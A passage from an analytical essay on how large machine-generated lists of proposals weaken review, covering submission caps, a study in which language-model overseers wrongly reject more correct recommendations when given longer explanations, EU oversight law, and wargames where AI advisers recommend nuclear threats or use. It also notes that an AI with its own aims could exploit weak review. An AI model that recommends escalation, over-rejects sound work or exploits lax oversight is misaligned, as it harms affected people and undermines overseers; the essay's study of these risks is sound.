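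When a machine has drawn up the list, the reviewer's judgment is hard to keep independent, because anyone who opens a listed case already knows that the machine proposed it. Designs without recommendations, like the tools-only version of Benk and Miller's word puzzles, have the same problem. An office could mix in cases that the machine did not propose, without telling reviewers which are which, but adding one for every proposal would double the workload.

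### Limiting the number of candidates

Reviewers have more time for each candidate if fewer candidates reach them. Computer science conferences have begun trying limits on submissions because AI has made papers much quicker to write. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, allowed each author at most five submissions for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the two previous meetings had received about 800 submissions each, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or more without new rules. STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions.

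The cap may still have helped, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. But the total can still grow under a per-author limit if more people submit.

ICLR, a much larger machine learning conference, set its limit at 20 papers per author, although fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded that the year before. The organisers thought a lower limit would be defensible but worried about junior researchers, who cannot always control how many papers their supervisors add them to. A second rule, which is more likely to matter, allows authors to submit only one paper with no qualified reviewer among its authors. Such papers made up about 20% of submissions the year before, and those that reached full review were accepted about half as often as papers with an author on the programme committee. ICLR acknowledges that the rule gives qualified researchers a reason to be listed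 as authors on work they did not do. STOC's organisers put ICLR's submissions for 2027 at 60,000, up from 20,000.

Research funders have the same problem. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a limit on applications per lead researcher after some people submitted large numbers, possibly with the help of AI, although relatively few applications came from people who averaged more than six a year (Federal Register, 2025). A year later, NIH already had a record of more than 35,000 applications under review in a single round. Most of its panels now discuss only 30% to 35% of applications instead of about half, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). The agency does not attribute the increase to AI, and it first cut back discussion to clear a backlog from a government shutdown.

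A limit on the total number of papers reviewed protects reviewing time more directly. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for computational linguistics conferences, sets one in its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026). From October 2026, each submission must come with a qualified person who will review or help run the process, or else enter a lottery for any spare capacity. The service introduced the policy after receiving about 17,000 submissions in May, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record.

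A lottery protects reviewers' time but does not select for merit. In the earlier list of 1,000 candidates, 100 were sound. Suppose reviewers have time for 100 candidates, and approve 90% of sound ones and 10% of unsound ones. A random 100 would include about 10 sound candidates, so the reviewers would take about 18 actions, half of them wrong. If the machine instead sent only the 100 it ranked highest, and 20 of those were sound, they would take 26 actions, 31% of them wrong. The other 80 sound candidates would still never reach a reviewer.

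An agency with its own machine is in a better position than a conference, because it can set the machine to send fewer proposals and doesn't have to worry about thousands of new authors submitting papers.

STOC also made each submission more work. Authors had to record a 20-to-30-minute talk about their paper, with a human author visible and speaking, or the conference would treat the paper as withdrawn. The talk is meant to show that the authors understand their own paper, which a finished manuscript no longer proves. The 1,665 papers were counted before the video deadline, so the final number may be lower.

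The requirement could also take up reviewers' time. At 25 minutes each, the talks would take nearly 700 hours to watch once, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* makes watching optional. Reviewers may also reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits, so a sound proof could be turned down because its author explains it badly.

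### Using another machine as the reviewer

Machine reviewers, like the one behind Claude Code's auto mode, do not get tired, but their bar can still move for reasons unrelated to the quality of the candidate action.

*Beyond Accuracy* analysed 4,551 judgments by five language models acting as overseers. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant to someone with several requirements, such as good food and low prices. The recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one, and the overseer could always see the customer review that exposed any error. The researchers varied the assistant's explanation of its choice. Some versions had no explanation, others had a four-step summary, and in the longest the assistant claimed to have checked each requirement in turn.

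Overseers wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations when given no account and 60% when given a detailed one, although one might have expected the longer account to make them approve more. They caught nearly all the flawed recommendations either way. In this study "yes" means reject, so the wrong rejections are false alarms, and the fall in the criterion c from −0.94 to −1.59 means a higher bar for approval. d' stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7.

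Going from no account to the longest one raised the rate of wrong rejections from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's Qwen model, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two older Claude models. Many of the wrong rejections occurred because customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described. Labelling the reviews lowered Qwen's rate with the longest account from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, longer accounts led Qwen and the two other models with freely downloadable weights to reject more correct work.

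A software update to the machine that proposes audits could therefore change the bar set by the machine overseer that checks them, even if the overseer itself stays the same. If the proposals come with longer justifications after the update, the overseer may reject more good audits. Its stated confidence would not necessarily reveal the problem, since Qwen was about 94% confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95% confident when it correctly accepted one. An office could shorten the justifications before the overseer sees them. It could also run seeded test items after each update, which is much cheaper with a machine than with staff.

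Whether a stricter overseer is a problem depends on what proportion of the candidates are sound. Detailed accounts reduced the share of flawed recommendations that got through from 1.4% to zero, but they also led to more wrong rejections. If half the candidates are sound, *Beyond Accuracy* calculates that this trade is worthwhile only when approving an unsound candidate is at least about fifteen times as bad as rejecting a sound one. But on the list of 1,000 candidates with 100 sound ones, the same change would lose 21 more sound candidates and stop about 13 more unsound ones, which would be worthwhile even if approving an unsound candidate were only twice as bad as rejecting a sound one. The 1.4% represents only about four mistakes, so neither calculation is precise.

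The study also made every error visible to a careful reader. An overseer with the same skill might still have approved the strike on the school in Minab, because the mistake was in the records themselves.

### A legal duty to oversee

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing, welfare and border control. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Another article requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

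Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. This requirement might have prevented some of the wrongful arrests in the United States, but the Act lets EU or national law waive it for police and border agencies where it would be disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as policing and welfare, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover targeting systems such as Maven or Lavender.

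A common objection is that requiring review does not ensure that reviewers have time to do it. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per reviewer. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each candidate can check 96 in an eight-hour day, so an agency with 1,000 candidates a day needs 11 reviewers. If it appoints only two, they will have less than a minute for each candidate, even if both have the required training and authority.

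A court might decide that this falls short of the effective oversight Article 14 requires. Staff who want more time could also use the duty to argue that their agency is breaking the law, not just overworking them. But they would have to win that argument case by case. A rule that tied the number of candidates to the number of reviewers, as ACL Rolling Review's does for papers, would settle it in advance.

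## Could a lowered bar contribute to a catastrophe?

A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. The argument that machine-made proposals could contribute to one rests on five claims:

1. Machines propose many more actions than people used to consider.
2. Human review gets weaker as the number grows.
3. A few of the proposed actions would do enormous, irreversible harm.
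4. Mistakes are correlated, because one system makes all the proposals.
5. Rivals gain an advantage over anyone who slows down to check.

More proposals, weaker review and a few terrible candidate actions would be enough to create a danger of catastrophe. Correlated mistakes would make extra checks less useful, and rivalry could keep institutions from slowing down even after they noticed the problem.

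The rise in volume is well established in targeting and software, but it is less certain that review has weakened. For example, Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but that result does not show whether they had lowered their bar or were paying less attention.

### One catastrophic candidate in 100,000

Suppose one candidate in 100,000 would be catastrophic if approved. The expected number of catastrophic approvals in a year is then the number of candidates that year, times 1/100,000, times the share of catastrophic candidates that reviewers miss.

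| Candidates a year | Share of catastrophic candidates stopped | Expected catastrophic approvals a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 5 |

With the short list and good review, an institution would approve a catastrophe about once in 2,000 years. A list of a million candidates would raise that rate a thousandfold, to once every two years. If the bar also fell so that reviewers stopped only half of the catastrophic candidates, the rate would rise another tenfold, to five times a year.

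A lowered bar probably can't explain even a tenfold increase in catastrophes. For reviewers of unchanged skill to go from missing 5% to missing 50%, c would have to fall by about 1.6. The largest drop in Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment was 0.34. A drop of that size would raise the share missed from 5% to about 10%, which would still roughly double the number of catastrophes.

Better review could hardly make up for the volume either. To get back to 0.0005 a year with a million candidates, reviewers would have to stop 99.995% of the catastrophic ones. Preventing the machine from proposing such actions would be more practical.

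The example also assumes that the number of catastrophic candidates grows with the length of the list. If the 999,000 extra candidates are all harmless, the expected number stays at 0.0005. Much of the disagreement about the argument is about this assumption.

### Are the gravest decisions too rare and too closely watched?

Leaders seldom have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and a longer list of vehicles and buildings does not make them face that decision more often. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Kenneth Payne, who studies AI and war at King's College London, told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use the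 weapons.

Some evidence also suggests that soldiers become more wary of a machine when more lives are at stake. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), as summarised in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a real targeting system. The participants were averse to the machine's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) describes an experiment that its author, Shereshevsky, ran with two colleagues. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a machine, but the difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

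However, a nuclear war could start with decisions that look much less grave than a launch. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* describes how a false warning might lead one country to put its nuclear forces on alert. The other country sees an unprovoked threat and responds, which seems to confirm the original warning. Officials may examine an alert less closely than a launch because it is easier to reverse, and a crisis can involve many such steps.

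A promise to keep humans in control of the launch does not cover the advice they get beforehand. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons also leaves out systems that give commanders ranked courses of action. The argument that a lowered bar could contribute to a catastrophe is therefore more convincing for the early steps of a crisis than for the launch itself.

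### Do AI advisers recommend escalation?

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three AI models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each of 329 turns, both sides privately chose an action from a menu that ran from surrender to full-scale nuclear war. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. Full-scale nuclear war was rare.

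The design of the game may explain some of this. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players could make any move they liked and set their own goals. They avoided war, and did so again after one side got new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they can't say whether the goals or the lack of a menu explains the difference from Payne's results.

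If goals do matter this much, whoever writes an AI adviser's instructions strongly influences what it proposes. An adviser that a government has told to win a dispute might fill the list with threats, while the same model with a broader goal might suggest talks.

Jensen and colleagues tested something closer to advice. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, with different countries in the deciding role, and asked each model to recommend a course of action. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Google's Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all, at 58%. An adviser could therefore look cautious on average and still make a few extreme proposals, which matter most in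 the example of one candidate in 100,000.

AI advice can also give leaders more peaceful options. *Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, 2024) describes a 2024 wargame about Taiwan in which a simulated AI security council offered a long list of recommendations each turn, including plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid. The human council concentrated on what it considered most pressing. A longer list could help a leader who would otherwise see only a choice between attacking and giving in.

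Models can use cautious language to justify increasingly forceful actions. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same crisis exercises that groups of American students had played. In the two-round exercises, both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. The models justified their choices mainly by appealing to stability, cooperation and reducing risk. A leader who judged the advice by its tone might not notice how far it had escalated.

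### Did people follow the advice?

Payne's games had no human players, and nobody had to act on the recommendations that Jensen and colleagues collected. In a *War on the Rocks* essay, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie (2026) argued that we can learn little from games between AI models about a nuclear conflict under human control. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, called for wargames in which researchers vary whether human players get AI advice, because much of what people think they know about the subject rests on theory.

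Tao ran an experiment for an undergraduate thesis written when GPT-4 was a leading model. The 113 participants faced five imaginary crises with North Korea. For each one they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of an attack and decide whether to strike first. In the final crisis the indicators looked fairly reassuring, but the supposed AI system put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a nuclear strike.

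| What participants had seen | Share who launched |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had made an obvious mistake in one of them | 9.1% |

People therefore followed an escalatory recommendation, but they may not have lowered their bar to do it. Participants generally launched when they thought the chance of an attack was above about 61%, so anyone who believed the AI's estimate of 67% would have launched by that standard. The advice raised participants' own estimates of the danger, so this looks more like automation bias than a willingness to strike on weaker grounds.

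The experiment was also very different from a real crisis. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and real leaders would probably be more reluctant to launch, though they would also be under much more stress. No group got the same advice from a human, who might have been just as persuasive. Encouragingly, one visible failure was enough to make participants check the evidence again.

Future officers seem harder to mislead than the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then saw advice and could change their answers. In the easier rounds, they followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 44% to 45% of trials.

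Overriding a machine isn't always safer. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system on the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, correctly identified an Iranian passenger plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it and shot the plane down. People who distrust machines in general may ignore a warning not to strike as readily as a recommendation to strike.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) describes an earlier nuclear exercise in which players were also sceptical of AI and had more confidence in human sources. These studies compared sources of advice or people's experience of them, but did not test whether a longer list of proposals made anyone more willing to escalate.

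### Mistakes that several checks all miss

An institution can require two people to approve every dangerous action. Suppose ten catastrophic candidates arrive each year and each person misses 5% of them. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same candidate one time in 400, so the institution will approve a catastrophe about once in 40 years. If both rely on the same misleading summary from a machine, the second person may catch nothing that the first missed, and the institution would then approve a catastrophe about once every two years.

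The same problem arises if the second reviewer is another machine. Tao gave GPT-4 the final crisis ten times without advice, and it never launched. It launched in four of ten runs when it saw the faulty assessment, and the older GPT-3.5 launched in nine. Tao recommends running separate systems in parallel without showing one system's output to another.

Newer models do not all make the same choices. In the escalation scenarios used by Jensen and colleagues, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. Repeated runs of the same model also varied, with all five giving the same answer for only 43% of prompts. This makes mistakes less correlated than the argument assumes, although inconsistent advice is itself a concern.

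Models still share some tendencies. Seven of the eight recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study built around a dispute over Greenland, all eight models tested became more escalatory when the researchers framed the scenario around coercion. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* found that models were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. League and Dawson point out that asking one model many times averages out random variation but not a bias that appears every time. Asking a different model may not remove that bias either.

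These calculations treat mistakes as accidents, but an AI system with aims of its own could also benefit from weak review.

### What if rivals punish delay?

Competition can lower the bar even if nobody is tired or careless. If wrongly striking first is 99 times as bad as wrongly waiting, the cost rule requires leaders to be 99% sure before they strike. If they come to fear that waiting will let a rival destroy their forces, wrongly waiting might seem 33 times as bad as before, and the bar would fall to 75%. A rival's faster targeting system could create that fear even if nobody plans to attack.

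Rivalry also affects how carefully states build their systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) gave workshop participants imagined futures to discuss, including one in which states that strictly limit AI fall behind rivals that do not. This scenario illustrates the worry but is not evidence that it will come true. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that countries that limit AI on their own would be at a disadvantage, and call for international commitments that each side can verify.

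But speed is not always an advantage. A country whose nuclear forces would survive an attack can wait for better information, and mistakenly starting a war would harm it far more than a few minutes' delay. The claim about rivals is strongest where a country believes it must use its weapons quickly or lose them.

### How past approvals can lower the next bar

A ratchet is a mechanism that turns easily in one direction but resists turning back. Approvals could work like this in three ways.

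Once an institution has approved an action on weak evidence, the next reviewer can cite that decision as a precedent when a similar case arrives. The Chicago officers who cited frequent gunshot alerts as a reason for a stop were using the machine's past output in a similar way.

Managers also plan staffing around the faster process. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of an earlier targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. If an army disbands the larger team, it can't easily return to slower review in a crisis. The remaining 20 people may also each have to accept more of the machine's work unchecked.

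Approved actions can then become training data for the machine's next version. In the earlier example with a long list and a lower bar, reviewers approved 98 sound candidates and 270 unsound ones. A developer who treated all 368 approvals as correct answers would train the reviewers' lower standard into the next version, which would suggest more candidates like these, probably with more confidence.

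Küsters and Conradie report that Ukraine already trains targeting models on real battlefield data. That does not show that each round of training lowers the bar further, because the effect depends on whether developers train on what people approved or on what later proved correct. Training on outcomes could improve the next round of proposals.

Institutions can also reverse course. Detroit police now run very few face searches, and curl's maintainers became stricter when weak reports overwhelmed them. In both cases, the mistakes were visible and someone had a reason to respond. A nuclear alert provides much less useful feedback. If no attack follows, officials may conclude that the warning was false, or that the alert deterred the enemy and that they should do the same next time.

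### A catastrophe made of ordinary approvals

Large-scale destruction can result from many candidate actions, none of them catastrophic alone. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that the laws of war have relied partly on armies being unable to attack every lawful target. The law permits strikes on military targets but does not require them, and armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they lack the capacity.

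An army with a machine that finds legitimate targets much faster could destroy far more without breaking the law or accepting weaker evidence. Even if the civilian harm from each strike were within legal limits, the total could be devastating.

Physical limits still matter, because an army needs aircraft, crews and bombs as well as targets. If these limit the number of strikes, a longer target list could make planners choosier. But well-supplied militaries have carried out thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and a nuclear power already has enough weapons for a catastrophe. Shereshevsky also leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would cause much less destruction without these machines.

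One response he discusses is to presume that a machine-assisted strike is illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would limit total harm even if reviewers never changed their standards, but a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

A state can coerce its own citizens on a large scale in a similar way. Investigating people takes staff, which limits how many a government can pursue at once. Robodebt removed much of that limit by raising debts automatically. A government that wanted to punish its critics could use the same method to send each of them a tax demand or a benefit cut. Each one might look routine to the official who approved it, so a review of individual cases could miss the campaign.
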